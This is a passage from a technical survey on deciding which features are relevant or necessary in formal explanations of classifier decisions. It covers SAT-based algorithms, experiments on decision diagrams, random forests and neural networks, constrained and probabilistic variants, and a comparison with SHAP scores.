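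The values of the vote variables depend on the input, so these variables need their own "there is" after the "for every", which gives the formula three layers of quantifiers instead of two. Asking the opposite question, whether every set containing t fails at least one check, brings it back to two layers, but the solvers were significantly slower on that version in most cases.

### One solver call for circuits and diagrams

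When the sufficiency check is easy, the formula can be written without the "for every", and an ordinary SAT solver can decide relevancy in one call. Huang and colleagues describe this method for d-DNNF circuits.

If the circuit rejects the instance, S is sufficient if the circuit accepts no input that agrees with v on S. To check this, the algorithm replaces each condition at the bottom of the circuit with a truth value. A condition becomes true if v meets it or if its feature lies outside S and is therefore free to change. Otherwise it becomes false. The algorithm then evaluates the gates, and the output is true exactly when the circuit accepts some input that agrees with v on S. This works because the parts feeding an AND gate share no features, so each part can be satisfied separately.

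When selectors replace a fixed S, a violated condition on feature i becomes "not sᵢ". The SAT formula contains two copies of the circuit. In one copy, the output must be false, which makes S sufficient. In the other, the target is always free and the output must be true, so S∖{t} is not sufficient. The formula also requires sₜ to be true.

The three-rule classifier is equivalent to the circuit

(x₁ and (x₂ or (not x₂ and x₄))) or (not x₁ and x₃ and x₄).

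For the rejected input (0,1,0,0) and target 3, the output of the first copy simplifies to "not s₁, or neither s₃ nor s₄". For this to be false, s₁ must be true, and so must s₃ or s₄. The second copy gives "not s₁, or not s₄". This must be true, so s₄ is false. The solver can therefore return {1,3} or {1,2,3}, and feature 3 is relevant. (The paper also names {1,4} as a possible result, which is a slip, since that set does not contain the target.)

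The two-check lemma makes the formula much smaller and faster to solve. Checking directly whether S is minimal takes one copy of the circuit per feature, plus one, while the lemma reduces this to two copies. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* compares the two encodings on 11 sentential decision diagrams learned from public datasets, with 183 to 513 features and 3,704 to 9,472 nodes. Each diagram was tested on 100 queries, each with a random rejected instance and a random target, with a limit of 30 minutes per query and ten hours in total. On the DNA dataset, the direct encoding averaged 23 million clauses, and the solver answered 5 queries in the ten hours. With the two-copy encoding, the formula had 91,000 clauses, and the solver answered all 100 queries in an average of 11 seconds each.

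With two copies, average times ranged from 0.5 to 22.7 seconds across the 11 diagrams. The slowest query, on the Plants dataset, took 951 seconds, but even on each of the four datasets with the longest delays, about 85 of the 100 queries took a few seconds at most. The same encoding needed at most 3.5 seconds per query for 22 diagrams compiled from electronic circuits, and at most 3.7 seconds for ordered diagrams with up to 21,816 nodes.

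The feature counts make these diagrams look more like deployed classifiers than they are. The counts include features generated by the learning program: the Audio dataset has 100 original features, but its diagram has 272. Some of the datasets were also not meant for classification. The experiments left out accepted instances, which need a diagram for the opposite decision, and that diagram may be a different size.

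### The guess-and-refine loop

For a random forest, checking sufficiency is itself a hard problem, so two copies of the model inside one SAT formula are not enough. Huang and colleagues instead use a SAT solver to propose a set P that contains the target, then test P with two sufficiency checks. If P fails, the algorithm adds a clause that rules out P and other sets that must fail for the same reason.

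```
clauses = none
repeat:
    find a set P that contains t and satisfies all clauses
    if there is none:
        answer NO
    if P is not sufficient:
        add the clause "include at least one feature outside P"
    else if P without t is not sufficient:
        answer YES
    else:
        add the clause "leave out at least one feature of P other than t"
```

The loop follows counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a pattern from hardware and software verification. It uses the model only to check whether a given set of features is sufficient for the decision.

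Take the majority classifier, the input (1,1,1,1) and target 4, the feature that the classifier ignores. One possible run is:

| Guess P | Is P sufficient? | Is P without 4 sufficient? | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | no | – | s₁ or s₂ or s₃ |
| {1,4} | no | – | s₂ or s₃ |
| {1,2,4} | yes | yes | not s₁ or not s₂ |
| {1,3,4} | yes | yes | not s₁ or not s₃ |
| {2,3,4} | yes | yes | not s₂ or not s₃ |
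| {2,4} | no | – | s₁ or s₃ |
| {3,4} | no | – | s₁ or s₂ |

The clauses now require at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 but allow at most one, so no set satisfies them all and the answer is no. Huang and colleagues print a run that ends after the fifth guess because it wrongly treats {2,3,4} as insufficient, though its answer is still correct.

For target 1, the solver might start with {1}, which is not sufficient and produces the clause "s₂ or s₃ or s₄". If the next guess is {1,2}, the loop ends and feature 1 is relevant, because {1,2} is sufficient and {2} is not.

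The loop always ends, since every clause excludes at least the set just tested, and with m features only 2ᵐ⁻¹ sets contain the target. It also never excludes a set that would have passed:

- If P is not sufficient, the new clause excludes P and its subsets, and no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient.
- If P∖{t} is sufficient, the clause excludes the sets that contain P∖{t}. All of these remain sufficient when t is removed, so they fail the second check.

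The solver usually needs more guesses to answer "no" than "yes". It can answer "yes" once it finds a single set that passes both checks, which may happen early, but a "no" requires clauses that together exclude every set containing the target.

Shorter clauses exclude more sets. In the example, after {4} fails, adding feature 1 shows that {1,4} fails too, which gives the clause "s₂ or s₃" straight away. Shortening a clause as far as possible leaves either a minimal contrastive set or a minimal explanation without the target. However, each attempt to shorten a clause requires another sufficiency check, and Huang and colleagues left this step out of their experiments.

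To find all the relevant features of a decision, each run of the loop can reuse results from earlier runs. After a "yes", dropping redundant features from P gives a minimal explanation. Every feature in it is relevant, so none of them needs a separate run. The clauses from insufficient sets hold for any target feature, so later runs can reuse them.

### Running times on random forests

Huang and colleagues tested the loop and the quantified formulas on 27 public datasets, using a laptop. Nine datasets had at most 16 features, and their forests had up to 30 trees. The other 18 had 21.5 features on average, and their forests had 100 trees, each 4 to 6 levels deep. For each dataset, they sampled up to 200 inputs and picked a random target feature for each input. They limited each query to 1,200 seconds and each dataset to five hours.

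On the small forests, the loop's average times never exceeded 0.05 seconds. The two solvers for quantified formulas, DepQBF and CAQE, were nearly as fast on the easiest datasets but much slower on others. On crx, a dataset with 15 features, CAQE averaged 12 seconds for "yes" and 37 seconds for "no", while the loop averaged 0.03 and 0.05 seconds.

On the forests of 100 trees, the loop answered every query within the limit. The average time per dataset ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 seconds for "yes" answers and from 0.1 to 62 seconds for "no" answers. The table shows results for five of the 18 datasets.

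| Dataset | Features | Share of yes | Time, yes | Time, no | Guesses, yes | Guesses, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann_thyroid | 21 | 26% | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 33 | 75 |
| allbp | 29 | 47% | 2.6 s | 4.3 s | 65 | 261 |
| kr_vs_kp | 36 | 71% | 0.6 s | 20.5 s | 285 | 11,261 |
| texture | 40 | 97% | 6.9 s | 62.0 s | 210 | 5,522 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 98% | 6.4 s | 0.6 s | 1,272 | 232 |

On kr_vs_kp, 34 billion sets contain the target and the algorithm made 11,261 guesses, so each clause excluded about three million sets on average. Ionosphere is an exception to the pattern that "no" answers take longer, but 98% of its answers are positive, so its average for "no" comes from about four queries. The 62-second figure for texture comes from about six queries.

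The quantified formulas were of little use at this size. Fifteen time-outs are enough to fill five hours, and on texture neither solver answered a single query. The best result was CAQE's on a dataset called ring, where it answered 58 of 200. (For DepQBF on the smaller crx forest, the paper's text reports 14 queries solved and 7 unsolved. Its table shows that the 14 were time-outs.)

The loop therefore has a clear advantage on forests of this kind. It is not known how its running time grows beyond 40 features, and the worst-case results do not rule out forests on which it would be impractically slow.

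### Running times on monotonic networks

The loop also works for monotonic classifiers, where each sufficiency check takes only two evaluations of the model. Huang and colleagues tested it on deep lattice networks, a type of neural network built to be monotonic. They ran 200 queries for each of the five public datasets used to train the networks. Average times were between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds, and the slowest query took 40 seconds.

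Running the network took at least 97% of this time, and the SAT solver took very little. On the slowest dataset, australian, a query needed 98 evaluations of the network on average, which took about 8 seconds in total, or 80 milliseconds each. That is slow for a network with so few inputs, so a faster implementation of the model would probably cut the times considerably.

### How often the answer was yes

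| Models | Method | Queries | Share of yes | Average time per dataset | Slowest query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential decision diagrams | Two copies | 11 × 100 | 85–100% | 0.5–22.7 s | 951 s |
| Deep lattice networks | Loop | 5 × 200 | 35–74% | 1.4–8.3 s | 40 s |
| Random forests, 100 trees | Loop | 18 × up to 200 | 26–99% | 0.1–6.9 s (yes), 0.1–62 s (no) | under 1,200 s |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers chose targets differently. For the diagrams, they drew targets only from features that appear in the model. For the forests, some targets were features that no tree tests, which are always irrelevant.

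Among the forests, the share of targets that are relevant tends to be higher where minimal explanations are long. On pendigits, the explanations found for relevant targets contained 10 of the 16 features on average, and 99% of targets were relevant. But many features can be relevant even when explanations are short. On allbp, the explanations contained 4 of the 29 features on average, yet 47% of targets were relevant, or about 14 features. A single explanation would therefore typically leave out most of the relevant features.

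### Boosted trees: listing every explanation

All these experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Later work on relevancy itself has mostly been theoretical, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes's 2025 algorithms are for decision trees. Apparently no one has published an experiment that runs the loop on boosted trees, although it is possible in principle because solvers can check sufficiency for these models.

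Listing a decision's minimal explanations is an indirect way to decide relevancy. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, do this for boosted trees to calculate what share of the explanations contains each feature. A feature is relevant exactly when its share is above zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* points out that one pass through a complete list settles relevancy.

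Their program collects both minimal explanations and minimal contrastive sets. In each round, it picks a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every explanation found so far. If changing those features can change the decision, they form a new minimal contrastive set. If not, the remaining features are sufficient, and the program extracts a new minimal explanation from them. Both collections are complete when there are no new sets left to try.

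For models with 25 trees of depth 3 per class, Yu and colleagues obtained complete lists on 11 tabular datasets, including criminal-record and credit data. They also completed the lists for images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, though some took more than 20 minutes. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, they stopped after two hours with partial lists. Logistic regression models, which are monotonic, were much easier. For two datasets about software defects, with 13 and 16 features, each complete list took less than a second.

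A partial list of minimal explanations can prove that a feature is relevant, but never that it is irrelevant. Listing them all can also take far more work than deciding relevancy, as it would for decision trees.

### Neural networks

Published methods do not decide relevancy for general neural networks. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) comes closest. It mentions the question of whether a sensitive feature can occur in some explanation as a reason for listing explanations, and it lists 100 minimal contrastive sets per image for two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and one on traffic signs. A pixel in any of these sets is relevant, but a pixel in none of them may still occur in a set that was not listed. The method considers only inputs within a small distance of the original image, so it shows that a pixel is relevant only with respect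 to those inputs.

Even with 30 processes running in parallel, Izza and Marques-Silva needed between 18 and 933 seconds on average to find one contrastive set, depending on the network.

The guess-and-refine loop would work for neural networks in principle, with a verifier (a program that proves properties of a network) doing the sufficiency checks, but the number of checks is a problem. In Izza and Marques-Silva's experiments without parallel processing, a check on one network for handwritten digits took about half a second. At that speed, the 11,261 guesses needed for an average "no" on the kr_vs_kp dataset would take over an hour and a half. The digits network could take far longer, because its inputs have 784 pixels and kr_vs_kp has only 36 features.

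Methods that compute only one explanation can handle larger problems. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates linear bounds on how much each pixel could contribute to a change of class. Freeing two pixels together can change the decision even if freeing either one alone would not, so the program adds up the bounds and frees a group only if the total is too small to change the decision. It then recalculates the bounds and repeats. An exact verifier can afterwards remove any redundant pixels left in the explanation.

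The whole procedure, which again considered only small changes to the image, took between 9 and 138 seconds on average for four networks trained on digits and traffic signs. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained explanations, without the exact verifier, for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture.

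The *FAME* paper calls the pixels it frees "irrelevant", meaning only that one particular explanation leaves them out. On one of the digit networks, the final explanations contained 114 of the 784 pixels on average. The pixels in each explanation are relevant with respect to the small changes considered, and any of the others may belong to a different explanation. If the exact verifier has not run, as with the ResNet, even pixels in the explanation may be irrelevant, because the set is sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

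## How the answers change when only some inputs count

The definitions so far test a set of features against every combination of values, including combinations that no real case could have. Instead, one can choose a range R of inputs that includes v and require a sufficient set to guarantee the class only within R. This range may contain the inputs that can occur, the rows of a dataset, or the inputs close to v. Most of the theory carries over. Adding features still keeps a set sufficient, minimal explanations are still the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the two-check lemma still holds, because none of the proofs relies on having every combination. The one-feature test for necessity also works, as long as the changed input lies in R. If every input in R has the same class, the empty set is sufficient and no feature is relevant.

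When R, the set of inputs that count, grows, any change that altered the class still alters it, so necessary features stay necessary. Relevancy can change either way, because a new input of another class can make a feature relevant or create a smaller contrastive set that makes a feature irrelevant.

### Constraints between features

*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) restricts R to the inputs that satisfy known constraints. In its example, a company decides which students to interview based on which of four courses they took: logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). It invites anyone who took L and K, or K and P, or P and A but not L.

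For a student who took only P and A, the only minimal explanation of the invitation over all 16 combinations is {L, P, A}, so P is necessary. But the school requires every student to take P or L, allows A only with P, and allows K only with A or L, which leaves nine combinations. Taking A now implies taking P, so the only minimal explanation is {L, A}, and P is irrelevant. P was necessary before only because the 16 combinations included students who took A without P, which the school doesn't allow.

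Gorji and Rubin compute such explanations by giving every impossible input the class of the decision being explained and then applying the ordinary definitions. They prove that every ordinary minimal explanation contains a constrained one. Giving impossible inputs the opposite class instead makes the explanations as long as possible.

Constraints can also make an irrelevant feature relevant. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) describes a classifier that accepts an input exactly when x₁ = 0. Without constraints, the only minimal explanation for accepting (0,0) is {1}. If the combination (1,0) is impossible, x₂ = 0 guarantees x₁ = 0, so {2} is also a minimal explanation. Feature 2 is then relevant, although the classifier's output does not depend on it, and feature 1 is no longer necessary.

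In this example, being useful, being relevant somewhere and being necessary somewhere are also no longer equivalent. Feature 2 is relevant, even though changing it alone never changes the class among the three possible inputs. The earlier proof fails because changing one value of a possible input may not give another possible input.

The encoding of a feature matters for the same reason. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on records of head injuries, with age split into seven yes-or-no features. For one patient, the only ordinary explanation includes "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". Under the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one group, "in age group 1" can replace both, so it becomes relevant and the other two stop being necessary. If age were a single feature with seven values, the two explanations would be the same.

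### Keeping only the explanations that cover most

Cooper and Amgoud regard explanations like {2} above as superfluous. They compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that agree with the instance on the explanation's features. {1} covers (0,0) and (0,1), while {2} covers only (0,0). Their coverage-based explanations exclude any sufficient set whose coverage is strictly contained in another's. This removes {2}, so feature 1 is necessary again and feature 2 is irrelevant.

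Comparing coverage can eliminate many minimal explanations. Suppose a model with 21 binary features uses only the last one, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. If every feature equals 1, feature 21 alone guarantees the decision, and so do any ten of the first 20. There are 184,757 minimal explanations, and all 21 features are relevant. Only {21} remains after the comparison.

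Someone asking what the model reads would want to make the comparison and discard the other 184,756 explanations, but someone asking which facts about a person are enough to predict the decision would want to keep them.

### What constraints do to the difficulty

If a program can quickly check whether an input is possible, necessity stays easy and relevancy stays in Σ₂ᵖ, because a possible input that agrees with the original on a set of features but has another class is still a short proof that the set is not sufficient. Relevancy also remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for DNF classifiers, forests and neural networks, since the problem without constraints is a special case.

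Decision trees, however, can lose their advantage. Take any DNF classifier D and an input v that it accepts. Add a feature u, and let the new model be a tree that tests only u and accepts when u = 1. For each rule of D, impose the constraint "if this rule holds, then u = 1". Fixing some of the original features to their values in v guarantees acceptance by the tree if and only if it guarantees acceptance by D, because u can be 0 whenever no rule holds. The minimal explanations for accepting v with u = 1 are therefore {u} and D's minimal explanations for accepting v. So relevancy is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a tree with a single test, if the constraints can be arbitrary clauses.

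The hardness in this construction comes entirely from the constraints, and simpler constraints don't cause it. If another decision tree describes the possible inputs, one can attach a copy of the classifier to each of that tree's "possible" leaves and label the other leaves with the class of the instance. The result is a single tree of polynomial size, so relevancy stays in P.

Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a given sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and that finding one takes at most as many of these tests as there are features. They do not classify relevancy for these explanations. It is in Σ₃ᵖ, one level above Σ₂ᵖ, because one can guess a minimal coverage-based explanation and then test it, but whether it is Σ₃ᵖ-hard appears to be open.

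### Answers from a sample

Often an auditor has no access to the model, only a table of inputs and decisions, so R consists of the table's rows. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) shows that both relevancy and necessity can then be decided in polynomial time. For each row of another class, the features on which it differs from the instance form a candidate contrastive set. The candidates that contain no smaller candidate are the minimal contrastive sets, as with the leaves of a decision tree. With n rows and m features, deciding relevancy this way takes O(mn²) time. Necessity takes only O(mn), since a feature is necessary exactly when some row of another class differs from the instance only in that feature.

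Their example has four binary features and seven rows. The classifier accepts (1,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), and rejects (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0). The instance to explain is (1,1,1,1). The rejected rows differ from it on features {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,4}, {1,2} and {1,4} respectively, and only the last two sets are minimal. A standard learning program fits the seven rows with a tree that tests only x₁. Marques-Silva and colleagues then supply the nine missing rows, not all of which match the tree.

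| Source of the answer | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal explanations | Necessary | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | {1} | {1} | 1 | 1 |
| Seven rows | {1,2}, {1,4} | {1}, {2,4} | none | 1, 2, 4 |
| All 16 rows | {2}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {2,4} | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |

The seven rows fit both the tree and the full table, so they cannot show which of the two is the model. If the model is the tree, the sample wrongly makes features 2 and 4 relevant. If it is the full table, feature 2 is necessary, but not according to the sample. The seven rows do not settle relevance or necessity for any of the four features, because in each case one way of filling in the missing rows gives "yes" and another gives "no". For example, feature 3 looks irrelevant everywhere in the table, but it would be necessary if the model rejected (1,1,0,1).

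"Necessary" is the only answer that a sample can settle by itself. If a row of another class differs from the instance in a single feature, that feature is necessary in every model that fits the data. More rows can overturn the answers "not necessary", "relevant" and "irrelevant".

*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) shows when a sample can support firmer conclusions. A set S of features is certain to be sufficient only if the sample contains every input that agrees with the instance on S, and all of these inputs have the instance's class. Any feature outside such a set is certainly not necessary. If such a set shares exactly one feature with a contrastive set from the data, that feature is certainly relevant, by the two-check lemma.

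In one of their examples, the sample shows that a classifier rejects (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,0) and accepts (0,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,0). For the instance (0,0,0,0), feature 1 is necessary, because changing it alone leads to acceptance. The set {1,2,4} is certainly sufficient, because the sample contains both inputs that match the instance on those features, and both are rejected. Feature 3 is therefore not necessary. The row (0,1,1,0) gives the contrastive set {2,3}, which shares only feature 2 with {1,2,4}, so feature 2 is relevant. The sample is not enough to determine whether feature 2 is necessary, whether feature 3 is relevant, or whether feature 4 is relevant or necessary.

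Proving from data that a set of features guarantees a decision takes many rows. If the set leaves ten binary features free, the data must include all 1,024 combinations of their values. On kr_vs_kp, a chess dataset with 3,196 rows and 36 features, Mencía and colleagues could certify on average only 0.42 necessary features per decision, another 0.83 relevant ones and 3.39 that are not necessary. On a car dataset that contains all 1,728 possible inputs, they could settle every case. An auditor who can query the model can decide necessity with a few chosen inputs, but proving relevance may still require checking every combination of the free features.

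Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and up to 250 features. Finding all the minimal contrastive sets took more than 250 seconds for only seven datasets, although the slowest took over eight and a half hours. Identifying the relevant and necessary features from these sets then took at most 1.12 seconds.

If no two applicants in the sample have exactly the same income, income alone is a sufficient set for every decision in it. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) suggest grouping the values of numerical features or treating two values as equal when they differ by less than a chosen amount. That amount affects which features count as relevant.

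### Inputs close to the instance

For an image classifier, the standard definition lets the free pixels take any values, including ones that produce pure noise. A distance-restricted explanation considers only inputs within a distance ε of v. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines these explanations and proves that the hitting-set theorem holds for them.

The sufficiency check now becomes a robustness query. A neural-network verifier normally searches for an adversarial example, which is an input within distance ε of v that has a different class. To test whether a set S is sufficient, the verifier holds the features in S fixed and varies only the others. S is sufficient if no adversarial example exists. To test whether a feature is necessary, the verifier varies that feature alone, and the feature is necessary if this produces an adversarial example. *VeriX* (2022)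 applies the same idea to networks that output a number, where S is sufficient if the output cannot change by more than a chosen amount.

The answers can change more than once as ε varies. Suppose a model flags a case when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, the instance is (0,0), and each feature may move by at most ε.

| ε | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal explanations | Status of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | the empty set | irrelevant |
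| 1 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} | relevant |
| 1.5 | {1} | {1} | irrelevant |
| 3 | {1}, {2} | {1,2} | necessary |

At ε = 1, both features must move to reach the threshold. At ε = 1.5, moving feature 1 alone is enough, so feature 2 becomes irrelevant. At ε = 3, moving feature 2 alone is also enough, so it becomes relevant again. A feature reported as irrelevant "near the instance" may therefore be relevant at slightly larger or smaller distances.

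Explanations tend to grow with the range. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) compares the two settings on heart-disease data, for models that add up the outputs of small networks. The explanations contained 29% of the features on average with ε = 0.1, and 61% with the full range of the training data.

Verifiers limit what can be computed for large networks. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), earlier methods could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. Relevancy can be decided without computing a minimal explanation, but the two-check lemma requires an adversarial example, which can also be hard to find. On networks with about 230,000 ReLU units and a limit of 60 seconds per query, several hours of searching per image found no counterexamples.

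Hardness proofs for this setting have concerned other questions. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), for example, extends a proof about the size of the smallest sufficient set to distance-restricted explanations. The complexity of relevancy follows from the earlier reduction for DNF classifiers, whose instance has the value 0 everywhere. Let each feature range from 0 to 1, and let a network accept when

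(sum of the rule units) + Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) > 0.

ReLU units can compute both parts, and neither is ever negative. The second part is positive unless every feature is exactly 0 or 1, so the network rejects exactly the binary inputs that the DNF classifier rejects. The two classifiers therefore have the same sufficient sets. With ε = 1 the neighbourhood contains every input, and for a smaller ε one can rescale the features so that ε replaces 1. Relevancy is thus Σ₂ᵖ-hard however small the neighbourhood is. The two checks remain NP and coNP questions, so relevancy is also in Σ₂ᵖ and is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

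### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Another way to shorten explanations is to tolerate some exceptions. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a set S sufficient if at least a fraction δ of the inputs that agree with v on S have the class κ(v). In one of their decision trees, {1,3} is a minimal explanation in the ordinary sense. Fixing only feature 3 preserves the class for 15 of 16 inputs, so at δ = 0.93 the explanation shrinks to {3}.

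Under this definition, adding a feature can lower the share, so the property that everything else depends on no longer holds. For example, the three-rule classifier rejects (0,1,0,0). The table shows the share of inputs it rejects when some features keep their values from (0,1,0,0).

| Features held | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| {1} | 0.75 |
| {2} | 0.375 |
| {3} | 0.625 |
| {4} | 0.75 |
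| {2,3}, {2,4} or {2,3,4} | 0.5 |
| {1,3} or {1,4} | 1 |

Feature 2 has the value 1, which favours acceptance, so holding it fixed makes rejection less common. At δ = 0.7, {4} is sufficient but {2,4} is not.

The minimal explanations at δ = 0.7 are {1} and {4}. Feature 3, relevant under the ordinary definition, is now irrelevant, and feature 1 is no longer necessary. Changing feature 1 alone still turns the rejection into an acceptance, so the one-feature test wrongly classifies it as necessary. The two-check lemma also fails. At δ = 0.5, the empty set is sufficient, so it is the only minimal explanation and no feature is relevant. Yet {2,3} is sufficient at that threshold and {2} is not, which would normally prove feature 3 relevant.

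Relevancy now has two meanings. Izza and colleagues call a sufficient set locally minimal if no single feature can be dropped from it, but such a set may still contain a smaller sufficient set. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and a classifier accepts when both are 0 or neither is. For the instance (0,0) and δ = 0.5, the empty set is sufficient, because the classifier accepts five of the nine inputs. Fixing one feature at 0 lowers the share to one third, and fixing both raises it to 1. So {1,2} is locally minimal, but the only minimal set is the empty one. Both features are therefore relevant if locally minimal sets count as explanations, but not if only minimal sets do. In experiments, the locally minimal sets that Izza and colleagues computed were usually also minimal, so the two meanings may rarely differ in practice.

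The answers also depend on how likely each input is. Izza and colleagues count all combinations equally. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) allows any probability distribution, including one concentrated around the instance.

The known hardness results concern small explanations. Koriche and colleagues note that finding the most reliable set of at most k features is NP-hard even for decision trees. For Boolean circuits, the problem is NP^PP-hard, where NP^PP is a class that combines an NP search with counting. Relevancy is at least as hard here as in the ordinary setting, because the ordinary setting is the case δ = 1. For decision trees, the shares take polynomial time to compute, so relevancy is in NP for locally minimal sets and in Σ₂ᵖ for truly minimal ones. Whether relevancy for trees remains in P, as it is under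 the ordinary definition, appears to be open.

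## Relevancy compared with feature importance scores

Relevancy sorts features into two groups without ranking them. In practice, the relevant group is much larger than a single minimal explanation (*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, 2023). Feature attribution methods instead give every feature a number meant to express its importance for the decision. The best known of these methods is SHAP. Since 2023, a group of researchers in formal explainability has argued that SHAP scores are misleading because they disagree with relevancy.

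### How a SHAP score is computed

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. A value function ν gives the worth of every set of players. Player i receives the average amount that i adds on joining, over all the orders in which m players can join:

Sv(i) = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · (ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)), summed over all sets S without i.

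For a SHAP score, the players are the features, and ν(S) is the model's average output over the inputs that agree with the instance on S. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that the output is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

The three-rule classifier accepts half of all inputs and rejects (0,1,0,0), so ν(∅) = 1/2 and ν(F) = 0. These are the steps for feature 2:

| S | ν(S) | ν(S ∪ {2}) | Weight | Contribution |
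|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| {3} | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/96 |
| {4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/48 |
| {3,4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/48 |
| {1}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,3,4} | unchanged by adding 2 | | | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1/12. The same calculation gives −3/8 for feature 1, −1/12 for feature 3 and −1/8 for feature 4. The four scores sum to −1/2, which equals ν(F) − ν(∅), as the sum of Shapley values always does.

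Feature 1 is necessary and has the largest score. Feature 2 is irrelevant, but its score is as large in magnitude as that of feature 3, which is relevant. Feature 2's value favours acceptance, so it counted against the rejection. Such features are irrelevant, but SHAP still gives them a score, with the opposite sign to the scores of features that supported the decision.

This happens in every monotonic classifier with 0/1 features. If the classifier rejects an input, holding a feature at 1 never helps guarantee the rejection, so every feature with value 1 is irrelevant. Such a feature still has a positive score whenever it is useful, because fixing it at 1 never lowers the share of accepted inputs and raises that share when no other feature is fixed.

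### The argument that the scores mislead

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from a claim in the early literature on these scores, that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of zero. The paper treats irrelevant features as the ones without influence. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision or to change it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses adversarial examples to describe the features needed to change the decision: if an input of another class differs from the instance in as few features as possible, all of those features are relevant.

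They then searched for disagreements in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features, with 16 instances each. The table combines their list with the additions in Marques-Silva and Huang's (2023) *Explainability is NOT a Game*. "Larger" means larger in absolute value. The last column gives the number of cases divided by the number of instances, which is an upper limit on the share of instances affected because one instance may contain several cases.

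| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Instances, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |
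| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores of the same sign | 55.03% | 10.5% |
| As above, and the irrelevant feature's score is larger | 11.65% | 1.1% |

The percentages of functions seem more alarming than the percentages of instances because a function counts if even one of its 16 instances goes wrong. Most four-feature functions also look nothing like a trained model.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that a score's sign reveals irrelevant features, although it does for feature 2, and the last two rows support them. A small example is the classifier that accepts when x₁ = 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. It rejects (0,0,1), and the only minimal explanation is {1}. Feature 2 is irrelevant here because x₃ = 1 already satisfies the second condition, but its score is −1/24, with the same sign as feature 1's −5/12.

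But the defence covers many cases. An instance has at most three irrelevant features, so the 781,696 cases in the first row involve at least 260,566 instances. At most 109,632 instances have an irrelevant and a relevant feature with the same sign. So in more than half of the instances where an irrelevant feature has a score, no relevant feature shares its sign.

### Functions built to disagree

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives constructions of these mismatches for arbitrarily many features, so they are not peculiar to tiny functions.

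A relevant feature can have a score of zero in a classifier built from two copies of any non-constant function, each with its own features, and a switch feature that selects which copy decides the output. With one feature per copy, the classifier returns x₁ when the switch x₃ is 0 and x₂ when it is 1. For the accepted input (1,1,1), the minimal explanations are {1,2} and {2,3}, so the switch is relevant. Fixing the switch lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2 when only feature 1 is already fixed, and raises it from 3/4 to 1 when only feature 2 is. These two changes have equal weights, so they cancel. Fixing the switch has no effect on the average when neither or both of the other features are fixed. In larger versions, the contribution from each set of fixed features is cancelled in the same way by that of the corresponding set with the two copies swapped.

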